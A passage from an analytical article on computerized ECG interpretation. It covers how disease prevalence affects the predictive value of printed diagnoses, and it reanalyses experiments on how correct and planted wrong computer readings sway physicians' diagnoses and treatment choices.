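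Suppose that a quarter of the patients on a cardiac ward have atrial fibrillation, and 0.5% of the people at a screening clinic for working adults. For comparison, 8.6% of the ECGs in De Bie's sample showed atrial fibrillation or flutter. For every 10,000 people, the same program would produce these results:

| | Cardiac ward | De Bie's sample | Screening clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with atrial fibrillation | 2,500 | 860 | 50 |
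| Correct readings of atrial fibrillation | 2,270 | 781 | 45 |
| False readings of atrial fibrillation | 83 | 101 | 109 |
| Positive predictive value | 96% | 89% | 29% |

The program's printed diagnosis of atrial fibrillation is nearly always correct on the ward but false about seven times in ten at the clinic. The clinic gets about as many false diagnoses as the ward but only one-fiftieth as many correct ones. With this program, most printed diagnoses of atrial fibrillation are false wherever fewer than about 1.2% of patients have it.

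Negative readings at the clinic are very reliable, as the program would miss atrial fibrillation in 5 of 9,846. This fits the conclusion of the Alberta Heritage Foundation for Medical Research's *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations* that the best programs may recognise normal ECGs as accurately as human readers.

Sensitivity and specificity vary somewhat between settings, though the example holds them constant. In De Bie's comparison, the programs' average false-positive rate for atrial fibrillation or flutter was 1.6% at heart rates below 100 and 3.5% at higher rates. Kraik and colleagues found errors in 31.7% of readings for patients under 60 and 46.4% for older ones. The software may therefore make fewer errors on healthy working adults. If the rate of false readings at the clinic were 0.2% instead of 1.1%, the positive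 predictive value would be 69%, still far below the ward's.

A program with a high predictive value can still miss most cases of a disease. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram analysis tools in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* tested an AI reader on 681 patients with an abnormally thick heart muscle, 24.8% of whom had atrial fibrillation. The reader's diagnoses of atrial fibrillation were right 96.6% of the time, but it gave that diagnosis to only 4.3% of the patients, so it missed more than four in five cases.

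Prevalence also distorts the predictive values in many validation studies, because researchers add abnormal ECGs to have enough of each kind. Herman and colleagues, several of whom worked for the company that makes the deep-learning system they tested, required at least 50 examples of every abnormality. Severe heart block is uncommon in practice, but 185 of the 504 ECGs used to test for it showed it. The system's positive predictive value was 88.5%. With the same sensitivity (70.8%) and specificity (94.7%), that value would be about 12% in a group where 1% of patients had severe heart block.

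Some conditions are much rarer than that in real screening. Kosing, Mureşan and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptomatic WPW Pattern Detected by School ECG Screening*, looked for signs of an extra electrical connection between the atria and the ventricles, which can in rare cases cause a life-threatening rhythm. Among 24,112 Romanian schoolchildren without symptoms, specialists confirmed 18 cases, or 0.075%. Even software with 99% sensitivity and specificity would have raised about 240 false alarms. The machines' rule-based software did not name the condition in any of the 18. It described five as a bundle branch block or a conduction delay, and one as a heart attack or poor blood supply. The researchers analysed the software's errors only in these 18 children, so the number of false alarms among the other 24,094 is unknown.

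## Experiments that show or withhold the software's own reading

An error on the printout does no harm if the physician notices it. To measure how the printed text affects physicians, researchers have had them read ECGs with and without it. The simplest experiments use whatever the software printed, right or wrong. On average, physicians read faster with the text and usually somewhat more accurately. But that average combines correct and incorrect computer readings, which have opposite effects.

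### Accuracy and speed on average

Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues (1989) reported an early experiment in *Potential Benefits of a Computer ECG Interpretation System for Primary Care Physicians*. Two primary care physicians and two ECG experts each read 115 ECGs from patients admitted to the family practice service of a Florida hospital, knowing only the patient's age and sex. They then got the tracings back with their own readings and the text from a Marquette program, and could revise their readings. The primary care physicians changed 103 of their 230 readings (45%), and the experts changed 90 of theirs (39%).

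The primary care physicians made 132 changes. Of these, 119 brought them closer to the computer's reading, 66 brought them closer to the experts, and 22 took them further from the experts. At least nine changes therefore moved a physician towards the computer's reading and away from the experts. The experts are an uncertain standard, because they agreed with each other completely on only 25 of the 115 tracings.

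Physicians who reread a tracing will change some answers even without new information. Nobody in this experiment reread the tracings without the computer's text, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with that text. Grauer and colleagues also point to a possible bias in the other direction. The physicians may have felt a need to defend the answers they had already written down, and might have agreed with the computer more often if they had seen its text from the start, as they do in everyday practice.

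Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The effects of computer-assisted electrocardiographic interpretation on physicians' diagnostic decisions*, tested 40 primary care physicians using ten simulated patients, each with a short case description and an ECG. With the computer reading, the physicians made the correct diagnosis more often and spent 25% less time on the ECG. The software misread the rhythm on two of the ECGs, and only 24% of the physicians corrected one error and 10% the other, according to a review by Lindow and colleagues.

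Cardiologists also benefit from seeing the computer's interpretation. In *The impact of computer-assisted test interpretation on physician decision making* (Brailer, Kroch and Pauly, 1997), 22 cardiologists read 80 ECGs each. The computer's text cut their reading time by an average of 28% and brought their readings closer to an expert benchmark, without adding false-positive diagnoses.

In *Do computer generated ECG reports improve interpretation by accident and emergency senior house officers?*, Goodacre, Webster and Morris (2001) found no clear benefit from the reports. Ten senior house officers, who were junior British hospital doctors, each read 50 ECGs, half with the computer's report. They made major errors on 22.4% of the ECGs without the report and 18.4% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The share of completely correct readings rose from 36.4% to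 41.6%, which could also be due to chance. With only ten doctors, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

The software made major errors on two of the 50 ECGs, or 4%. If the doctors had copied its report every time, they would have made far fewer major errors than they did. In this experiment, disregarding correct readings led to more major errors than following incorrect ones could have.

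The largest experiment was reported in *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023). It tested 892 people, including nurses, medical students, residents (physicians in specialist training), primary care physicians and 123 cardiology trainees, but no fully qualified cardiologists. According to GE HealthCare, 71.8% of the participants had received five hours of ECG training or less.

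The participants read 30 ECGs, each with a brief clinical statement about the patient. They then read the same 30 in a new order, along with a rule-based program's reading of each. Accuracy rose by 15.1% (apparently percentage points), and the average time per ECG fell by 52 seconds. Confidence hardly changed, rising by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 2. Every professional group became more accurate, with gains from 10.9% for the cardiology trainees to 19.9% for the medical students.

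These figures probably overstate the computer's contribution. Everyone read the ECGs without the computer first, so by the second phase they had already studied each tracing and each patient's description, and had become used to the test. Familiarity could explain part of the gain in accuracy and perhaps much of the time saved. Comparison with a control group that read the ECGs twice without the computer would have shown how much familiarity contributed.

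Two of the study's authors, Ian Rowlandson and John Beard, worked for GE HealthCare, which makes 12SL and has promoted the results. The abstract does not name a funder. In an interview for GE HealthCare's *When—and where—can ECG algorithms help humans?*, Kashou says that the software greatly helped with the main rhythm and with urgent findings such as STEMI. He also describes it as complementing human judgment rather than replacing it.

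An average gain of 15% could still include a loss on the ECGs that the computer misread. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes how an average hid such losses in mammography, where software marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Earlier studies had concluded that the software helped on average or made no difference. A closer analysis found that it reduced errors by some readers on some cases but increased errors by some readers on other cases. Even readers who said they distrusted the software could make these extra errors.

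### Right and wrong readings counted separately

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) made the separation for ECGs in *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*. Their participants were residents in internal medicine. The experiment was a randomized crossover trial, in which every participant works under both conditions. The residents read two equally difficult sets of ECGs:

| | Set A | Set B |
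|---|---|---|
| First group of residents | Without the computer reading | With the computer reading |
| Second group of residents | With the computer reading | Without the computer reading |

Because every resident worked under both conditions, an unusually good group could not make one condition look better. Each set appeared in both conditions, so differences in difficulty cancelled out. No resident saw the same ECG twice, which avoided the problem of familiarity in the experiments by Grauer and Kashou.

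Two cardiologists determined what each ECG showed and whether the computer had read it correctly. Blinded graders then marked the residents' answers separately for each finding. A single ECG can have several findings, such as a rhythm, a conduction delay and signs of an old heart attack.

| | Computer reading hidden | Computer reading shown | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all findings | 48.9% | 55.4% | +6.5 |
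| Correct answers where the computer was right | 53.1% | 68.1% | +15.0 |
| Correct answers where the computer was wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% | −8.4 |
| Agreement with the computer where it was wrong | 34.6% | 67.7% | +33.1 |

The overall gain and the gain from correct readings were both much larger than chance would plausibly produce. The loss of accuracy from wrong readings was less certain. If wrong readings had no effect, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 13% of the time (p = 0.131). This does not show that wrong readings are harmless, because the range of effects compatible with the results, calculated from the p-value, runs from a gain of 2 or 3 points to a loss of about 19.

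The increase in agreement with wrong readings was much clearer (p < 0.0001) and four times as large as the loss of accuracy. The two changes would have been about equal if every resident who adopted the computer's wrong answer had given up a correct one.

The residents evidently did not always give up the correct answer when they accepted the computer's wrong one. When shown the computer's reading, they gave the correct answer 48.3% of the time and agreed with the wrong reading 67.7% of the time. These percentages add up to 116%, so they cannot be non-overlapping shares of the same answers. A resident could probably do both on the same ECG, for example by naming the rhythm correctly but also copying a false statement about an old heart attack. If so, the accuracy score did not reflect some of the false diagnoses that the computer added.

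More worryingly, the table shows that residents who saw the computer's text agreed with it about as often when it was wrong (67.7%) as when it was right (68.1%). The second figure is their rate of correct answers where the computer was right, since a correct answer there is the same as agreement with the computer. Without the text, their answers had matched 53.1% of the right readings and 34.6% of the wrong ones. Whether they agreed with the computer was therefore some indication of whether it was right before they saw the text, but almost none afterward.

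### Agreement and influence

The 67.7% overstates the share of residents whom the computer misled, because residents who had not seen its text gave the same wrong answer in 34.6% of cases.

Such coincidences are common because both physicians and software misread difficult tracings. For example, small P waves among premature beats can lead both a resident and a program to wrongly diagnose atrial fibrillation. If the resident has the printout, the record will show a physician agreeing with a wrong reading, even though the resident would have made the same error without it.

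The computer's influence is the difference between the two conditions:

influence = agreement with the reading shown − agreement with the reading hidden = 67.7% − 34.6% = 33.1 points

In 100 cases with a wrong reading, about 35 residents would have made the computer's error without seeing its reading, and another 33 made it when they saw the reading. The other 32 avoided it either way. The wrong reading therefore misled about half of the 65 who would otherwise have avoided the error. These are net figures, so if seeing the wrong reading made a few residents look harder and avoid an error they would have made alone, it must have misled a few more than 33 others.

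Hillson's two misread rhythms show why a condition that hides the computer's reading is necessary. If 24% of the physicians corrected the computer on the first rhythm and 10% on the second, up to 76% and 90% accepted its error. These rates do not measure the computer's influence, because some physicians might have misread the rhythms without it. The computer's text would account for 56 points of the 76% if 20% of physicians would have misread the first rhythm on their own, but only 6 points if 70% would have.

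The same applies to studies of ordinary patient records. Lindow and colleagues checked whether Swedish primary care physicians had corrected false computer readings of atrial fibrillation, and all of the physicians had been able to see the computer's text. Such records can show how many false readings physicians failed to correct, which matters most for patients, but they give only an upper limit on how many of the physicians' errors the computer caused.

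Tsai's trial is also limited because it used the software's own errors. Software makes many of its mistakes on difficult tracings, so the trial cannot show how residents would respond to a wrong reading of an easy one. To test that, experimenters have to choose the tracing and attach a wrong reading to it, as in Southern and Arnsten's *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009).

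### The findings outside both groups

Without the computer's reading, the residents were correct on 53.1% of the findings the computer had read correctly and 56.7% of those it had read incorrectly, but on only 48.9% overall. An average cannot be lower than every part of it, so either Tsai and colleagues calculated the total differently from its parts, or there was a third group of findings on which the residents did worse than 48.9%.

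The most likely candidates are findings that the cardiologists identified and the computer did not mention, since the computer was neither correct nor incorrect about them. They would also tend to be subtle, which fits the residents' low score. If they made up a third of all findings, for example, the residents working alone got at most about 40% of them right.

This third group could also explain why the overall gain was only 6.5 points. A printout gives no direct help with a finding it leaves out, and it may do harm. According to Alberdi and colleagues, when an aid does not flag a finding, people may miss it because they stop searching before they have examined all the evidence, or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting it. The percentages for right and wrong readings do not show whether either happened to Tsai's residents.

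### How often the computer would have to be wrong

The figures for right and wrong readings can be combined to estimate when the computer stops helping. A right reading raised accuracy by 15.0 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.4. If *w* is the share of readings that are wrong, the gains and losses cancel out when:

15.0 × (1 − *w*) = 8.4 × *w*

This gives *w* = 15.0 / 23.4, or about 64%. On these figures, showing the computer's text improves average accuracy as long as less than about 64% of its readings are wrong.

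Published error rates are well below that, including 31.3% from Chiu and colleagues and 39% from Poland. These rates count a whole ECG as wrong if any part of it is, whereas Tsai scored individual findings. The share of individual statements that are wrong should normally be lower than these rates.

The break-even point is uncertain because the size of the loss is uncertain. If the true loss were 19 points, near the largest loss consistent with Tsai's results, the break-even point would fall from 64% to 44%, which is still above the published error rates. The calculation leaves out findings that the computer did not mention and any false diagnoses that the accuracy score did not count. It also assumes that other physicians would gain and lose as much as these residents did, but Goodacre's junior doctors gained less from a program that was nearly always right.

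A program's error rate can be far below the break-even point overall but above it for one diagnosis. In the earlier screening-clinic example, about 71% of the printed diagnoses of atrial fibrillation were false. If Tsai's figures applied there, showing the atrial fibrillation diagnoses would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points on average. Any overall score would hide this loss because it would include the clinic's thousands of correct negative readings.

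The biggest weakness of the calculation is that it treats all errors as equally serious. A resident who correctly adds a slight conduction delay gains as much as another loses by missing a heart attack. Suppose instead that each answer lost to a wrong reading does *k* times as much harm as each answer gained from a right one does good. The losses then become 8.4 × *k*, and the computer does more harm than good above these values of *k*:

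| Share of readings that are wrong | Change in average accuracy (points) | Value of *k* at which harm equals benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +12.7 | 16 |
| 31.3% | +7.7 | 3.9 |
| 40% | +5.6 | 2.7 |
| 64.1% | 0 | 1 |

At an error rate of 10%, the lost answers would have to be 16 times as important as the gained ones to outweigh them. At 40%, less than three times as important would be enough. The value of *k* could be below 1, since a correct printed warning of a heart attack may save a life while many wrong statements are trivial. *k* depends on which findings the computer gets right and wrong, which Tsai's percentages do not show.

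In their experiment, Grauer and colleagues judged only 14 of the primary care physicians' 132 changes clinically important and 63 unimportant. Eleven of the 14 concerned acute heart attacks. The physicians added the diagnosis twice, removed it twice and revised its likelihood seven times. An average over all 132 changes would mostly reflect the other 118, few of which were likely to affect treatment.

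Both experts saw a probable or definite acute heart attack on eight of the same tracings. On three of those eight, the computer did not strongly indicate one. One of the three came from a 53-year-old woman with a heart attack developing in the lower wall. The program printed "normal sinus rhythm" and a "nonspecific" abnormality of the ST segment and T wave. All four physicians had recognised signs of the heart attack before they saw that text. If one of them had dropped the diagnosis because of it, the error would have counted as only one lost finding on a score like Tsai's.

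## Experiments that plant a wrong diagnosis

Researchers who plant a wrong diagnosis can put a serious error on any tracing, even one that is easy to read, and show it to every participant. But they also choose the computer's error rate, and some have set it far above the usual rate of real software.

### One false reading of ischemia

In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten tested 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine at teaching conferences. The residents heard a brief case presentation, took a handout from a concealed stack, interpreted its ECG and chose a treatment. Every handout had the same ECG, but some also had a false computer reading of acute ischemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The others had no computer reading.

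The false reading did not significantly change the residents' interpretations (p = 0.62). But 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularization, a procedure to reopen or bypass a blocked artery, compared with 10% of those who did not (p = 0.01). Among residents who themselves diagnosed ischemia, the rates were 54% and 25% (p = 0.048).

The group sizes appear in a doctoral thesis by Goddard (2012), *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*. Her counts and the published percentages together imply these results:

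| | False reading shown | No computer reading |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 56 | 49 |
| Diagnosed ischemia | 28 (50%) | 20 (41%) |
| Diagnosed ischemia and recommended revascularization | 15 | 5 |
| Recommended revascularization without diagnosing ischemia | 2 | 0 |

If the residents who saw the false reading had diagnosed ischemia only as often as the others, but had still chosen treatment as they did after each diagnosis, about 26% of them would have recommended revascularization. So roughly 16 of the 20 extra percentage points came from how residents chose treatment after interpreting the electrocardiogram. Tsai's trial and most of the later experiments scored only interpretations, so they may underestimate the effect on treatment.

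The share of residents who diagnosed ischemia was 9 percentage points higher when they saw the text. With so few participants, the true effect could be anywhere from a decrease of 10 points to an increase of 28, so the experiment does not show that the text left interpretations unchanged.

The printed text may have worked as a second opinion. A resident who suspects ischemia may hesitate to recommend an invasive procedure, and a matching computer reading removes some of the doubt. Relying on the reading would be sensible if the computer were usually right, and these residents had no way of knowing that it was wrong. They were also responding to a hypothetical case with a single ECG, so the effect might have been larger or smaller with another tracing or a real patient.

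### Half the proposals false

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals in the Interpretation of the 12-lead Electrocardiogram* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes a much larger experiment at the University Hospital in Brno, in the Czech Republic. The participants were 15 junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other fields, such as oncology and gastroenterology. They were in their third year of postgraduate training on average, and all regularly worked in the emergency department.

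Each fellow read the same 100 ECGs three times, which gave 9,000 readings. Three experienced cardiologists had agreed on the correct diagnoses. Eleven tracings were normal and 23 showed life-threatening conditions. The fellows worked from paper copies, without a time limit and without any information about the patient. The three phases were four weeks apart:

- In phase 1 there was no computer diagnosis, and the fellows wrote their own.
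- In phase 2 each ECG came with one proposed diagnosis, which the fellows could confirm or replace. Half of the proposals were deliberately false.
- In phase 3 each ECG came with four proposals, one of them correct, and the fellows had to choose.

Half of the fellows did phase 2 before phase 1, so practice should not have favoured either phase. Phase 3 always came last, and no fellow learned their results until the end.

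The cardiology fellows agreed with 89.6% of the correct proposals and 30.7% of the false ones. The other fellows agreed with 87.5% and 42.3%, respectively. The difference on false proposals could be due to chance (p = 0.13), since each group had only 15 fellows.

Both groups were far better than Tsai's residents at distinguishing right from wrong readings. One likely reason is that a planted error can contradict an obvious finding, while Tsai used the software's own errors. The Brno fellows may also have become suspicious, because so many proposals were false.

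The paper does not report how often fellows who saw no proposed diagnosis gave the planted wrong one, so 30.7% and 42.3% are upper limits on the computer's influence. They are probably closer to the true influence than Tsai's 67.7%, because few people will arrive at an arbitrary false diagnosis on their own.

Two cardiologists graded every answer as correct, almost correct, incorrect or dangerously incorrect. A dangerously incorrect answer was one that could deprive a patient of urgent treatment or lead to unnecessary or dangerous treatment. One ECG showed a heart attack in the side wall of the heart together with right bundle branch block, a conduction delay. The cardiologists graded a fellow's answer as almost correct if it named only the heart attack and dangerously incorrect if it named only the conduction delay. Another ECG showed an extra electrical connection between the atria and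 the ventricles. They graded a diagnosis of unspecific conduction disorder as incorrect and a diagnosis of recent heart attack as dangerously incorrect.

These grades could have shown whether false proposals mainly cause trivial or serious mistakes. The paper plots the rates of dangerous errors without giving the numbers, and its statistical model is based only on whether an answer was correct.

### What the drops of 43 and 59 points measure

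*Automation bias in medicine* (Bond and colleagues, 2018) reports that accuracy fell by 43.20% among cardiology fellows and 58.95% among the others when they saw an incorrect computer diagnosis. The paper uses the same 9,000 readings from Brno as the earlier one, so it does not independently confirm that paper's findings.

The drops look enormous, but they do not compare false proposals with unaided reading. A conference talk from the same year, *Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms*, gives the percentages behind them:

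| Correct answers | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| With a correct proposal | 84.86% | 86.38% |
| With a false proposal | 41.66% | 27.43% |
| Difference in points | 43.20 | 58.95 |

The drops are in percentage points, measured from the fellows' accuracy with a correct proposal. They therefore combine the harm from a false proposal with the loss of help from a correct one. A fellow who cannot identify a rhythm will be right with a correct proposal and wrong with a false one, even though the fellow would also have been wrong with no proposal.

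The odds ratios in the first Brno paper can be used to separate the benefit of a correct proposal from the harm of a false one. The odds of a correct answer are the number of correct answers divided by the number of all others, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two conditions. Novotny and colleagues give odds ratios of 10.87 for a correct proposal, 4.43 for four proposals and 1.40 for no proposal. They list no ratio for a false proposal, so that must be the condition the others are compared with. The often-quoted 10.87 therefore compares a correct proposal with a false one. Compared with no proposal, a correct one multiplied the odds by about 7.8 (10.87 / 1.40) and a false one by about 0.71 (1 / 1.40).

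Averaged over both groups, the fellows were right 85.6% of the time with a correct proposal and 34.5% with a false one. The ratio of 1.40 implies that their unaided accuracy was about 42%. On this estimate, a correct proposal raised accuracy by about 43 points and a false one lowered it by about 8, close to the 8.4 points in Tsai's trial. The harm from false proposals would therefore account for less than a sixth of the published drop in accuracy between the two conditions.

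The true loss may be slightly larger, because the model also adjusts for confidence, which false proposals reduced. The model's confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because it has no term for the individual fellow or tracing, although each fellow contributed 300 readings. The paper also does not specify whether everyone received false proposals on the same 50 tracings. If they did, and those tracings were harder or easier than the rest, the difference in difficulty would distort every comparison between correct and false proposals.

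Fellows who rejected a false proposal often still missed the right diagnosis. The cardiology fellows agreed with 30.7% of the false proposals and gave the correct answer in 41.66% of cases. In the remaining cases, more than a quarter of the total, they rejected the proposal but did not fully identify the right diagnosis. For the other fellows, this share was about 30%.

### Confidence under false readings

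A false reading would do less damage if physicians felt unsure whenever it misled them, since they might then ask a colleague. The Brno fellows rated their confidence in every answer from 1 to 10. For correct answers the averages were:

| | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| No proposal | 7.95 | 6.96 |
| Correct proposal | 8.40 | 7.47 |
| False proposal | 7.76 | 7.05 |

Fellows who overruled a false proposal were less confident than those who confirmed a correct one, by 0.64 and 0.42 points. Most of that gap arose because correct proposals raised confidence. Cardiology fellows were only 0.19 points less confident when they overruled a false proposal than when they had no proposal, and the other fellows were marginally more confident.

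Confidence correlated only weakly with accuracy in every condition, with correlations from 0.12 to 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper's abstract gives the correlation as about 2, which is impossible. Cardiology fellows were more confident than the others even when their answers were dangerously incorrect.

Bond and colleagues rescaled the confidence ratings, because one person's 8 may be another's 6, and concluded that false proposals make confidence an even worse guide to accuracy. In the rescaled data, the correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.256 to 0.198 for cardiology fellows and from 0.190 to 0.151 for the others. The pattern is less consistent in the original ratings, where the non-cardiology fellows' correlation was higher with false proposals (0.15) than with correct ones (0.12). Bond and colleagues also trained a program to predict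 whether an answer was right from the physician's confidence, age, experience and specialty. Its predictions were correct 64.67% of the time, only 6.56 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Asking physicians to seek help whenever they felt unsure would therefore miss many of their errors.

### Four proposals instead of one

The fellows did surprisingly well with four proposed diagnoses. The odds ratio of 4.43 corresponds to an accuracy of about 70%, compared with 42% unaided and 60% in phase 2, where half of the single proposals were false. Novotny and colleagues suggest that a single diagnosis anchors readers, pulling their judgment towards it, while several prompt deliberate comparison. They tentatively recommend that ECG machines print more than one diagnosis.

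The design allows a simpler explanation than a reduction in bias. Phase 3 was a multiple-choice test that always included the right answer, while phase 1 asked the fellows to produce a diagnosis from memory. Suppose a fellow knows the answer on 42% of the tracings and guesses on the rest. Picking at random from four options would bring the score to about 57%. Ruling out two of the three wrong options each time before guessing would bring it to 71%, slightly more than the fellows achieved.

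The list in phase 3 also let fellows select the full diagnosis. In phase 1, a fellow who recognised a heart attack but left out the accompanying conduction delay was marked only "almost correct".

Practice is another possible cause, since the fellows had seen every tracing twice by phase 3. Novotny and colleagues acknowledge they cannot fully rule out this "self-training", though they point to the four-week gaps and the lack of feedback. They also concede that real software would not always include the right diagnosis.

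It is also unfair to compare four proposals that always include the correct diagnosis with single proposals that are wrong half the time. Accuracy was higher with one correct proposal (85.6%) than with four proposals (70%). On the Brno figures, single proposals would match that 70% if about seven in ten were correct. A fair test would show some physicians a program's first choice and others the same program's four most likely diagnoses, including cases where all four are wrong. Cairns, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *A decision support system and rule-based algorithm*, tried software that offers several suggestions. Accuracy rose, but not significantly.

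### Later experiments

*Influencia de la interpretación computarizada en la lectura del electrocardiograma* (Martínez Losas, Higueras Nafría and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in Madrid whose design falls between Tsai's and one that plants a diagnosis. The researchers used the machine's own readings but chose 12 ECGs so that six readings were right and six wrong. At the start of an ECG course, they randomly assigned 123 physicians to read the ECGs with or without the computer's text.

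The computer's text raised the share of correct answers from 54.7% to 62.8% when it was right and lowered it from 35.8% to 21.1% when it was wrong. The loss (14.7 points) was almost twice the gain (8.1), the reverse of Tsai's result. At these rates, the text would lower average accuracy if more than about 36% of the computer's readings were wrong. The corresponding threshold was 64% in Tsai's trial and about 84% according to the estimates from Brno. The 36% threshold is within the range of published error rates for whole ECGs, such as the 31.3% that Chiu and colleagues found and the 39% that Kraik and colleagues found.

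So the limit depends heavily on the tracings, and 12 are too few to settle it. One ECG, with a complete block between the atria and the ventricles, accounted for most of the gain in Madrid. Only 46.3% of physicians identified it alone, compared with 82.1% with the computer's help. Two of the six misread tracings were so difficult that hardly anyone got them right in either group, so the text could do no measurable harm there. The other four were:

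| Correct answers | Without the text | With the wrong text |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm | 76.1% | 57.1% |
| Extra connection between atria and ventricles | 52.2% | 32.1% |
| Brugada pattern, a sign of a risk of sudden death | 47.8% | 19.6% |
| Pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart | 32.8% | 16.1% |

Accuracy on these four cases fell by an average of 21 points. The ventricular tachycardia is the most worrying, because three-quarters of the physicians recognised it unaided and accuracy still fell 19 points with the wrong text.

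The version in the *American Journal of Emergency Medicine*, *The Influence of Computerized Interpretation of an Electrocardiogram Reading*, adjusts for age and the number of ECGs a physician reads each week. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.09 for a correct computer reading, and the conference abstract gives 0.33 for an incorrect one. Odds ratios calculated from the raw percentages are closer to 1, at about 1.4 and 0.5.

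The same team repeated the experiment with 125 nurses for *La interpretación computarizada del electrocardiograma*. The odds ratio for a wrong reading, 0.29, was similar to the physicians'. In percentage points the loss was much smaller, because the nurses seldom got those tracings right in the first place. Apart from the ventricular tachycardia and the pericarditis, no more than 12% of them identified any of the misread ECGs unaided. (The pericarditis figures in the nurses' table are identical to the physicians', apparently a copying error.)

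For *SPICED-ACS*, Knoery, Bond and colleagues ran an online survey in 2019 in which 91 clinicians, including doctors, nurses and ambulance staff, decided whether each of 36 ECGs showed a STEMI. Most of the ECGs came with an invented percentage, presented as the computer's certainty that the ECG showed a STEMI. A high percentage roughly halved the odds of a correct answer compared with no percentage (odds ratio 0.49).

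This is weak evidence of automation bias. A high certainty percentage was incorrect for the normal and borderline tracings, which made up two-thirds of the set, so the result may partly reflect which ECGs were shown with one. The team found no significant difference when they compared correct and incorrect percentages directly. The paper also reports that showing a percentage improved overall accuracy, but by its own counts accuracy was lower with a percentage (1,868 of 2,535 readings correct, or 73.7%) than without one (574 of 727, or 79.0%).

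### How large the effect is

The results look less scattered when all of them use unaided reading as the baseline:

| Experiment | Outcome | No computer text (%) | Wrong text (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson, 1995 | Wrong answer | 70.2 | 87.3 | 17 |
| Tsai, 2003 | Wrong answer | 43.3 | 51.7 | 8 |
| Madrid physicians, 2016 | Wrong or incomplete answer | 64.2 | 78.9 | 15 |
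| Brno, 2017 (estimate) | Wrong or incomplete answer | 58 | 65.5 | 8 |
| One false reading of ischemia, 2009 | Diagnosed ischemia | 41 | 50 | 9 |
| One false reading of ischemia, 2009 | Recommended revascularization | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Tsai, 2003 | Same wrong answer as the computer | 34.6 | 67.7 | 33 |

An incorrect computer reading raised the share of wrong answers by 8 to 17 percentage points. It had a larger effect on how often physicians agreed with the computer's specific error and on which treatment they chose. Hillson's figures come from Goddard's thesis. Even without the computer's text, 70% of the primary care physicians' answers were wrong.

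Papers on automation bias often cite a pooled estimate that wrong computer advice increases the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, but the calculation is in Goddard's thesis. She combined four experiments, three of which were ECG studies, by Hillson, Tsai, and Southern and Arnsten. In the fourth, nurses looked for medication errors using either computer-generated or handwritten orders. Participants got 231 of 427 decisions wrong with wrong advice and 172 of 407 wrong without it, and the pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

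The 26% is the relative increase in wrong decisions, not the rate at which clinicians follow wrong advice. The absolute increase was 12 percentage points, from 42% to 54%.

Goddard's estimate depends partly on the outcome she chose for Tsai's trial. She used wrong answers, which gives a ratio of 1.19, whereas agreement with the computer's error would have given 1.96. For Southern and Arnsten's experiment, her totals are 112 and 98, exactly twice the number of residents. The counts fit if she added the residents who diagnosed ischemia to those who recommended revascularization, counting each resident twice. The double counting hardly affects the estimate, because that experiment had less than a tenth of the weight. More importantly, all four studies contributed several decisions per person, and treating these as independent makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

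Other researchers count how often people abandon a correct answer after seeing wrong advice. Goddard found rates of 6% to 11% in four studies of clinicians using diagnostic software or other electronic information. Rosbach and colleagues measured about 7% when 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. These rates are lower partly because the denominator can include cases where the advice was right or the first answer was already wrong. In Berner's study, for example, the rate was 21 of all 272 cases.

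Some recent trials have the same baseline problem as the Brno drops. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, physicians received advice from a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. The trial compared physicians whose advice contained errors with physicians whose advice was error-free, not with physicians working alone.

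### Trust when half the readings are wrong

Half of the single proposals in Brno and half of the machine readings in Madrid were wrong, a higher error rate than in any of the studies of ordinary ECGs. People usually trust an aid less once they notice its errors. Goddard cites research showing that performance suffers or people stop using an aid when its reliability falls below about 70%. When an aid is highly reliable, users stop checking it. A physician whose machine is nearly always right may therefore be easier to mislead than the Brno fellows were, in which case the experiments would underestimate the effect of a single false reading in practice.

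The fellows kept using the proposals, though, and agreed with about 62% of them overall. This made sense for most fellows, because copying every proposal would have made them right half the time, compared with an estimated 42% for the average fellow working alone.

Dratsch's mammography experiment, by contrast, built up trust first. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, the supposed AI was right on the first 10 images and wrong on 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. This 60-point gap is close to the 59-point gap for the non-cardiology fellows in Brno, despite the lower error rate and the correct readings at the start. The tasks are too different for this similarity to show that the error rate is unimportant.

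Southern and Arnsten's residents saw only one reading, so they could not learn during the experiment that the computer was unreliable. Any trust they had in it came from their work, which makes their response to a false reading more realistic in this respect than the Brno fellows'. To isolate the effect of the error rate, researchers would have to show several groups the same false readings and vary only how many of the other readings were wrong. The Brno data could provide a partial answer, because the fellows read the ECGs in batches of 20. If their agreement with the computer fell from the first batch to the last, they were probably losing trust in it, but neither Brno paper reports that comparison.

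## Which physicians correct the computer

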